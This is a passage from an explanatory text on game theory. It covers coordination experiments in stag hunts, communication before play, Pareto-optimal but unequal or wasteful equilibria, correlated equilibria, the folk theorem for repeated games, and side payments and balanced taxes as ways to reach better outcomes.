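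James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected in 1996 that the result also requires mistakes to be about equally likely at both equilibria. Suppose the error rate is ε when the ten hunters are hunting hares but only ε⁵ when they are hunting the stag, perhaps because people take more care when they have more to lose. The probability of leaving the stag equilibrium is then on the order of ε¹⁰, while the probability of leaving the hare equilibrium is on the order of ε⁹. When ε is small enough, the group spends most of its time hunting the stag.

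### Coordination in large and small groups

The best-known experimental evidence of failure to reach a payoff-dominant equilibrium comes from John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, who published it in 1990. According to Crawford's account, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating. Each student's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

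Any profile in which everyone chooses the same effort is an equilibrium. If all choose 7, each gets $1.30, and if all choose 1, each gets $0.70. But a student who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

The students began with a wide range of efforts, and by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing it. When they restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students clearly understood the payoffs and had just seen almost everyone choose 7, but this didn't give them enough confidence to keep choosing it.

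Pairs of students did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, efforts showed no clear trend.

Comparing only efforts 7 and 1 shows why group size matters. Effort 7 is the better choice if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose it. With one partner, a player needs to be at least 50% sure of that person. With 15 others who choose independently, the player needs to be more than 95% sure of each, because 0.95¹⁵ is only 0.46. The efficient profile is a payoff-dominant equilibrium in both cases.

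In *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, Devetag and Ortmann report that several other teams have replicated the collapse. But they conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in and outside the laboratory, because the classic design made success unusually difficult. Groups did better when experimenters raised the payoff of the efficient equilibrium or lowered the cost of effort, although neither change affects which profiles are equilibria. More time can also help. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* describes a 1998 experiment by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart in which one of six groups reached the efficient equilibrium when they played 10 rounds, but five of six did when they played for longer.

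History can also matter. In a related experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, which one cautious person usually can't lower. Groups of nine nearly always settled on their first-round median, even though a higher one would have paid everyone more.

### Does talking help?

Russell Cooper and several co-authors studied coordination between two players. An early version of this work, *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), found that players usually reached an equilibrium, but not always the payoff-dominant one. Changing the payoffs of a dominated strategy, one that a player should never use, could change which equilibrium they reached, possibly because players thought some opponents might use it anyway.

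In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues then let players announce their intentions. In their stag hunt, a player who chose hare earned 800 points whatever the other player did, and a player who chose stag earned 1,000 if the other did too and 0 otherwise. Aumann's argument doesn't apply to this game, because someone who intends to choose hare has no reason to mislead the other player.

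Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested the argument in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*. They had 160 people in Manchester play either Cooper's game or one in which hare paid 900 against stag and 700 against hare. In the second game, as in our stag hunt, each player wants the other to choose stag, and stag is worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 7/8. Charness ran a similar test in Barcelona. One of his versions used our payoffs, multiplied by ten and paid in pesetas.

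| Experiment | Does a hare player want the other to choose stag? | Who announces | Both choose stag, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | no | one player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | no | both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | no | both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | yes | both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, our payoffs | yes | one player | 17% | 86% |

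The results from Manchester partly support Aumann. Players announced stag about equally often in both games. When both players had announced it, more than 96% of choices were stag in the first game, but fewer than half were in the second. In the second game, talk also raised the share of pairs who chose different actions from 27% to 47%. On these figures, the average payoff fell slightly, from 649 points to 638, although more pairs reached the efficient equilibrium.

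The Barcelona results go the other way. Across three versions of the stag hunt, senders promised stag 95% of the time, and 94% of those who promised it chose it. To check whether people felt bound by a written promise, Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of them did. People lied when they gained by it, so the promises in the stag hunt worked because keeping them was in the sender's interest once the receiver believed them.

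An earlier draft, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), also supports Farrell's point about timing. In its experiment, senders had to choose their action before writing the message. After a promise of stag, both players chose stag only 46% of the time, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages.

It is unclear why promises worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Only one player sent a message in Barcelona, while both did in Manchester, but two-way messages worked better in Cooper's game. The Barcelona messages were also on paper instead of on a computer screen. The experiments refute the claim that a promise never conveys anything in such games, but they also show that Aumann identified a real weakness in some promises.

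### What predicts efficient play

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) looked for a better predictor than payoff dominance or risk dominance. They pooled data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants and no communication. They also ran a new experiment with 70 students, who played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new opponent each round.

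Their main measure is the size of stag's basin of attraction. This is the largest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. In our game it is 1/8, and stag is risk-dominant whenever it exceeds 1/2. In all 16 of the new games, two stag players got 90 points each and two hare players got 60. The other payoffs varied, as in these six games:

| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Stag's basin | Chose stag in round 15 |
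|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 97% |

(Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant in every row, so payoff dominance cannot explain the differences between rows. Players generally chose stag more often when the basin was larger, and this relationship became stronger as they gained experience. Risk dominance alone predicted choices less well. Stag is risk-dominant in the third row but not in the second, yet fewer people chose it in the third. In the fifth row's game, one session ended with more than 90% of players choosing stag, while another fell below 20%.

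The pooled data vary even more. Among games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. Some of this variation probably reflects how often the same two people expected to meet again. People also chose stag much more often when they played one game at a time than when the same game was one of 16 on the screen. To test whether dislike of risk explained the low rates of stag, Dal Bó and colleagues paid some participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make them neutral towards risk in points, but this made almost no difference.

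Differences between people may explain part of the remaining variation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag are also significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. To predict how a particular group will play, one would therefore need to know about its members and their past as well as the payoff table.

### When players want different equilibria

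In the battle of the sexes, the players disagree about which Pareto-optimal equilibrium is better, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. Neither one risk-dominates the other, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 2 in both. Player 1 would lose two units and player 2 one by leaving film A, and player 1 would lose one and player 2 two by leaving film B.

The players miss each other if both go to their own favourite film or if both give way. In the mixed equilibrium they meet only 4/9 of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than even the player who gives way gets at a pure equilibrium. Each pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal and can be a reasonable prediction, but if the players act on different ones, both get nothing.

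An announcement by one player should settle the matter, since the other does best to follow it. Simultaneous announcements are less useful because both players may name their own favourite. Suppose they follow matching announcements and otherwise fall back on the mixed equilibrium. If each announces their own favourite with probability r, they are indifferent between the two announcements when

2(1 − r) + (2/3)r = r + (2/3)(1 − r),

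which gives r = 4/5 and an expected utility of about 0.93. A second round of announcements after a mismatch raises this to about 0.996. More rounds bring it closer to 1, but never above it. Even with unlimited talk of this kind, each player can expect no more than the less favoured player gets at either pure equilibrium, because they gain from agreeing but delay by holding out.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared one-way messages with one and three rounds of two-way messages. Players reached an equilibrium significantly more often when they could communicate. They could do better still by acting on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss.

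### Unequal and wasteful equilibria

Now suppose we are sure that the players will play a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. It can still leave one of them with nothing. In the television game that Bonanno describes, let both contestants care only about their own winnings, in thousands of dollars:

| | Split | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| **Split** | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
| **Steal** | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Sarah steals and Steven splits, she gets everything. She would lose 50 by switching to split, and he would get nothing whichever ball he chose, so this is an equilibrium. It is also Pareto-optimal, because no other outcome gives Sarah as much. The same is true with the roles reversed. The equal division is Pareto-optimal too, but it isn't an equilibrium, since either contestant could gain by stealing.

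The sum of utilities does not distinguish these three outcomes either, because it is 100 in each. An observer who objects to the unequal ones needs a welfare function that gives some weight to equality, such as maximin or the Nash product. The unequal equilibria are also doubtful predictions. Steven has no reason to prefer splitting, and he does better by stealing if he thinks Sarah might split.

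A Pareto-optimal equilibrium can also have a very low sum of utilities. Suppose a factory owner can install a filter that would lower the owner's utility from 5 to 4 and raise a downstream neighbour's from 0 to 100. The neighbour has no choices to make, so the only equilibrium is for the owner not to install the filter. This equilibrium is Pareto-optimal because installing the filter would make the owner worse off.

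If the two players' utilities are comparable, the equilibrium gives a total of 5 out of a possible 104. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the loss arbitrarily large without affecting the equilibrium or its Pareto optimality. The Pareto criterion therefore doesn't limit how much one player may lose for a small gain to another. Any profile that gives one player more than every other profile would is Pareto-optimal, however little the other players get.

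### Harm to people outside the game

In many games, the players' choices also affect people who aren't players and whose utilities don't appear in the payoff table. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both suspects prefer joint silence to joint confession, but if they are guilty, their victims may prefer that both confess.

We can measure such harm in the Cournot duopoly, where the firms sell Q units in total at a price of 12 − Q each and have no production costs. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for these units minus what they do pay. On a graph of price against quantity, it is a triangle with base Q and height Q, so its area is Q²/2. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profit.

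| | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest joint profit | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Price equal to cost | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Moving from the Cournot equilibrium to the largest joint profit is a Pareto improvement for the firms if they share the output equally, since each then earns 18 instead of 16. But buyers lose 14 while the firms together gain 4, so total surplus falls by 10. Buyers are better off when the firms fail to reach their own Pareto frontier, which is one reason antitrust law forbids firms to agree on prices or quotas.

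A rule that limited each firm to 3 units would make the outcome with the largest joint profit an equilibrium. That equilibrium is efficient if only the firms' payoffs count, but the rule would make buyers worse off.

Counting the buyers as a third player, with consumer surplus as their utility and no choices to make, does not solve this problem, because the equal division of the largest joint profit remains Pareto-optimal. Any change that helps the buyers harms at least one firm, and the Pareto test gives firms the same veto over harmful changes that it gives buyers. The Cournot equilibrium does become Pareto-optimal, since any profile that leaves buyers at least as well off has an output of at least 8, and a larger output would reduce the firms' total profit below 32.

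The outcome with the largest joint profit is no longer Pareto-optimal if buyers and firms can also make payments to each other. The firms could raise their output to 8 units in return for 9 from the buyers, which would leave the firms with 41 instead of 36 and the buyers with 23 instead of 18. Only an output of 12 is then Pareto-optimal, because any other output gives a smaller total surplus, and the surplus gained by moving to 12 could be shared to make everyone better off. Whether the high price is efficient therefore depends on whether such a deal is available, and thousands of separate buyers may have no way to make one.

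## Changing the game so that better profiles become equilibria

Players who expect a bad equilibrium may be able to change the game before they play it. They can take advice from a mediator, arrange to play again or promise to pay each other. The changed game can have equilibria with utility profiles that no equilibrium of the original game has.

### Private advice from a mediator

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium with a game in which a mediator raises the total utility. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, use a version that fits two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge:

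| | Insist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In each pure equilibrium, one driver insists and the other yields, for a total payoff of 5. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver insists with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 2, for a total of 4. The largest total is 6, when both yield, but then either driver would gain by insisting.

Suppose a mediator picks a cell at random and tells each driver only his or her own action. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of (Insist, Insist), (Insist, Yield), (Yield, Insist) and (Yield, Yield). The drivers follow the advice if four conditions hold:

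- Player 1 insists when told to if 4b ≥ a + 3b, or b ≥ a.
- Player 1 yields when told to if c + 3d ≥ 4d, or c ≥ d.
- Player 2 insists when told to if 4c ≥ a + 3c, or c ≥ a.
- Player 2 yields when told to if b + 3d ≥ 4d, or b ≥ d.

The expected total is 5(b + c) + 6d. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 5 − 5a + d, which is highest when a = 0 and d is as large as possible. Since d cannot exceed b or c, it is at most 1/3. The mediator should therefore pick each of the three cells other than (Insist, Insist) with probability 1/3, which gives a total of 16/3, or 8/3 for each driver.

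This works only if the advice is private. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "insist" or "yield". Both actions then have an expected payoff of 2, so the driver has no reason to disobey. If the mediator announced the advice to both drivers publicly, both would disobey whenever it was (Yield, Yield). A public coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives each driver an expected payoff of only 2.5.

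Without incentive constraints, correlated play can reach any payoff pair in the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4). The correlated equilibrium payoffs fill a smaller quadrilateral inside it, with a third of the area and corners (5/3, 5/3), (4, 1), (8/3, 8/3) and (1, 4). At the lowest corner, the mediator picks each cell except (Yield, Yield) with probability 1/3. The drivers would follow this advice too, although their expected total payoff of 10/3 is lower than at any Nash equilibrium.

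Players can sometimes do without a mediator. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 survey, describes learning rules that leave no player wishing they had consistently replaced one of their actions with another. If everyone learns this way, the long-run frequencies of the profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily the best one.

Advice cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player would follow a recommendation to cooperate, but a mediator who can act for the players can. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mediators who announce in advance how they will act for anyone who delegates to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting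 and 0 by cooperating, so both delegating is an equilibrium.

### When three or more players randomise

Rudov and colleagues prove that in nearly all games, if three or more players randomise at a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has higher total utility. This result compares the Nash equilibrium only with profiles that the players would be willing to follow, whereas Dubey's theorem compares an equilibrium with every attainable profile.

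Counting explains the simplest case. Suppose k players each mix two actions, so that 2ᵏ profiles have positive probability, and consider small changes to these probabilities. The changes must add up to zero, which is one equation. Each mixing player is indifferent between the two actions, and will still follow either recommendation if the changes preserve that indifference. This adds two equations per player. The number of independent directions of change is therefore at least

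2ᵏ − 2k − 1,

which is 1 for three players, 7 for four and 1,003 for ten. Players who don't mix strictly prefer their current action in nearly all games, so small changes don't tempt them to deviate.

A small enough step in any of these directions, or in the opposite direction, leads to another correlated equilibrium. Total utility is linear in the probabilities, so if it falls in one direction, it rises in the opposite one. It could stay constant in both, but only by coincidence. Adding an amount to one player's utility that depends only on the others' actions would normally make total utility vary along that line without changing the correlated equilibria.

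With two players the formula gives −1, so it guarantees no direction of change. In nearly all two-player games, every Nash equilibrium is an extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria. Whether correlation raises total utility depends on the payoffs. In Aumann's game, correlation raises the total from 4 at the mixed equilibrium to 16/3, but it cannot change the total in a zero-sum game. It also cannot help the firms in our Cournot duopoly, because their only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

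A larger total may still leave some players worse off. Rudov and colleagues prove that in nearly all games with n players, if at least 8 + log₂ n of them randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium makes everyone better off. In a game with 1,000 players, 18 are enough. The threshold grows slowly because each additional randomising player doubles the number of utilities that can be raised at once in the proof. The condition is not necessary, since Aumann's game has only two players and a correlated equilibrium still gives them (8/3, 8/3), compared with (2, 2) in the mixed equilibrium.

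They also give an example with a very large population. Each person can stay at home, which gives a utility of 0, or join a protest, which gives 8θ(1 − θ) − 1 if a share θ of the population joins. Joining is better than staying at home only if θ is between about 0.15 and 0.85. At any Nash equilibrium, everyone's utility is close to zero, because people at home would join if joining gave them noticeably more.

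A mediator can raise the average utility to 0.41. With a probability of 77%, the mediator tells a random 65% of people to join and the rest to stay at home. Otherwise, it tells everyone to stay at home. Those who hear "join" know that 65% will be there, and they gain 0.83. Those who hear "stay at home" think that if they joined, they would have a 45% chance of being alone and losing 1, and a 55% chance of gaining 0.83, so they are indifferent between joining and staying at home. Sending about 60% of people every time would raise the average to 0.55 if everyone obeyed, but those told to stay at home would join.

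### Playing the game again

Suppose the players play the game repeatedly and see what everyone did in earlier rounds. They value a unit of utility in the next round as much as δ units now. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, can represent impatience or the probability of another round.

The equilibria of a repeated game can be drawn in the same plane as those of the original game, by plotting average utilities per round with later rounds discounted:

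1. Draw the correlated region. Patient players can average any point in it by varying their actions from round to round.
2. For each player, find the lowest utility that the others can hold that player to, assuming the player replies as well as possible. Game theorists call this the minmax value.
3. Keep the points that give every player more than this value.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax value is 1, because a player can guarantee 1 by defecting and the other player can prevent any higher payoff by defecting too. The part of the correlated region where both players get at least 1 has corners (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3), and covers two thirds of the correlated region.

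The folk theorem states that if δ is high enough, every point in this region is the average utility profile of some equilibrium of the repeated game. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses this standard formulation and examines which networks of players the theorem holds for. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minmax value, because the player could get at least that much by playing a best response in every round.

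To sustain mutual cooperation, both players can cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Permanent defection is itself an equilibrium, so the threat is credible. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

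If δ is the probability of another round, this means that the game must last at least two rounds on average.

Less equal divisions can require more patience. For example, the players could alternate between (C, C) and (D, C), which gives them averages close to 4 and 1.5 when δ is close to 1. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the rounds when both should cooperate. Defecting would give him 5 at once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. He cooperates only if 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which means δ must be at least about 0.84.

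In the repeated game, unlike in a single round, a player's incentives depend on how much they benefit from the other's cooperation, because the other can threaten to withdraw it. If we again subtract 3 from each player's utility whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation gives each player 0 while the minmax value is still 1, so they cannot sustain it however patient they are.

The simplest threat is to return to an equilibrium of the one-round game. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) notes that patient players can use such threats to sustain any feasible profile that gives each of them more than their worst one-round equilibrium. In the Cournot duopoly, this means a profit of more than 16 for each firm. A harsher threat can sustain more unequal divisions. A firm that makes 12 units drives the price to zero and holds its rival to a profit of 0, but it also earns nothing. It will carry out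 this threat only if the punishment is temporary and it would be punished for refusing.

Repetition adds good equilibria without removing bad ones. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for every δ. When δ reaches 1/2, the price of stability falls from 3 to 1, but the price of anarchy stays at 3. The folk theorem is therefore little help in predicting what players will do, since it allows payoffs close to (1, 1) as well as (3, 3).

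The players must also not know which round is last. If they did, both would defect in that round, so neither could reward cooperation in the round before, and by the same reasoning both would defect in every earlier round. *Refundable Deposits* proposes using deposits to restore cooperation. The threats also work only if players notice when somebody defects. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) aims to extend the folk theorem to players who observe each other's actions only imperfectly.

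### Promising to pay

Suppose that before playing the prisoner's dilemma, each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 2.5 if the other cooperates. The utilities become:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **D** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any promise above 2 has this effect, because 2 is the most a player could originally gain by defecting. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

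In the drawing, a payment moves a point along a line with slope −1. If players can transfer utility in this way, they can in principle reach any division of the largest total, including points outside the correlated region. In the prisoner's dilemma, these divisions form the line u₁ + u₂ = 6. Without payments, players who repeat the game can reach only one point on that line, (3, 3).

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is costless and rights are clear, people will agree on an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie tested this idea in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, journal version 2005), using games in which players make simultaneous promises before they act. Although everyone knows the payoffs and the promises are enforceable, the outcome can still be inefficient because players use promises to steer the game in their own favour.

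The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Suppose player 2 has promised to pay 2.5 if player 1 cooperates. Player 1 can promise to hand that money straight back, and to pay 1.1 if she defects while he cooperates. After all payments, the utilities are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 now always does better by defecting, and player 2 does better by cooperating when player 1 defects. Player 1 gets 3.9 instead of 3, while their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.

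Whatever he promises, she can do this by returning his payments and adding slightly more than 1. So each player can get almost 4 by choosing the right reply to the other's promise. They cannot both get that much, because their total is at most 6. At least one of them therefore wants to change their own promise under any pair of promises, including the pair that makes cooperation dominant.

In Jackson and Wilkie's example, two people can each pay 5 towards a public good. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Each gets 2 if both contribute, but could get almost 3 by manipulating the other. Earlier economists had found that promises to match other people's contributions lead to efficiency. Jackson and Wilkie explain that this result holds only if the players can't make other kinds of promise, which they would prefer to make.

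Promises can even spoil a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give this example:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The equilibrium (Swerve, Straight) has the largest total payoff, 3. But player 1 can promise to pay 20 if it occurs, which would leave her with −19. Going straight is then better for her whatever player 2 does, so player 2 swerves. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but the total payoff falls to 2.

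### Small promises and balanced taxes

Geffner and colleagues solve this problem by having the players make promises over many rounds, with a cap on how much each can add per round. The process continues only while everybody agrees. In their example, (A, A) gives 0, 0, (B, B) gives 10, −3, and the other two cells give −2, −2. Player 1 adds 1 per round to what she will pay player 2 at (B, B). After six rounds, (B, B) gives 4, 3, and they play it. If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both play (A, A), which remains an equilibrium because no single round of promises is large enough to change that.

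They prove that this procedure works in any finite game with an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs. If the cap is small enough, every division of the largest total payoff that gives each player more than this equilibrium does is an equilibrium outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, these divisions fill the line segment from (5, 1) to (1, 5), excluding its endpoints.

Player 1 may doubt the threat that supports the procedure, which is that player 2 will play A if she stops. If she stops after five rounds, (B, B) already gives 5, 2 and is an equilibrium, so both players would do better there than at (A, A). The players must also agree on how to divide the total, which is a new battle of the sexes. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default rule, such as an equal division of the gains.

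Players can sometimes reach better profiles without paying each other. Geffner and colleagues prove that a similar procedure, in which players promise only to destroy some of their own utility, can support any pure profile that gives everyone more than a given equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could promise to destroy 2.5 after defecting against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 2.5 instead of 5, and mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium. Mutual defection would also remain an equilibrium, so the game would have the structure of a stag hunt.

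An outside regulator can also arrange the payments. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, consider taxes and subsidies that always add up to zero. The Cournot duopoly provides a simple example. If the firm that produces more has to pay its rival 3 for each unit of the difference, firm 1 maximises

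q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + 3(q₂ − q₁).

Firm 1's best output is (9 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (9 − q₁)/2. In equilibrium each firm makes 3 units, pays nothing and earns 18 instead of 16, but buyers are worse off.

Yan and colleagues prove that, with three or more players and suitably concave utilities, a regulator can turn any profile whose total utility is at least that of the original equilibrium into a Pareto-optimal equilibrium that leaves nobody worse off. For the equilibrium to be Pareto-optimal with two players, a small change in at least one player's choice must also leave the other player's utility unchanged, as in Dubey's theorem. Payments between the two cancel out, so a small change in that choice must leave the total of their original utilities unchanged too. This holds for both firms' choices when they make 3 units each.

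A regulator who favours one player in the welfare function can reduce the total gain available to share. In one of Yan and colleagues' two-player examples, a regulator who weights both players' original utilities equally picks a profile whose total is 8 higher than at the original equilibrium. Giving player 1 twice as much weight moves the target to a profile where the gain is only 7. Yan and colleagues find that giving priority to one player can even eliminate the gain, so that nobody benefits, not even the player the regulator meant to favour.
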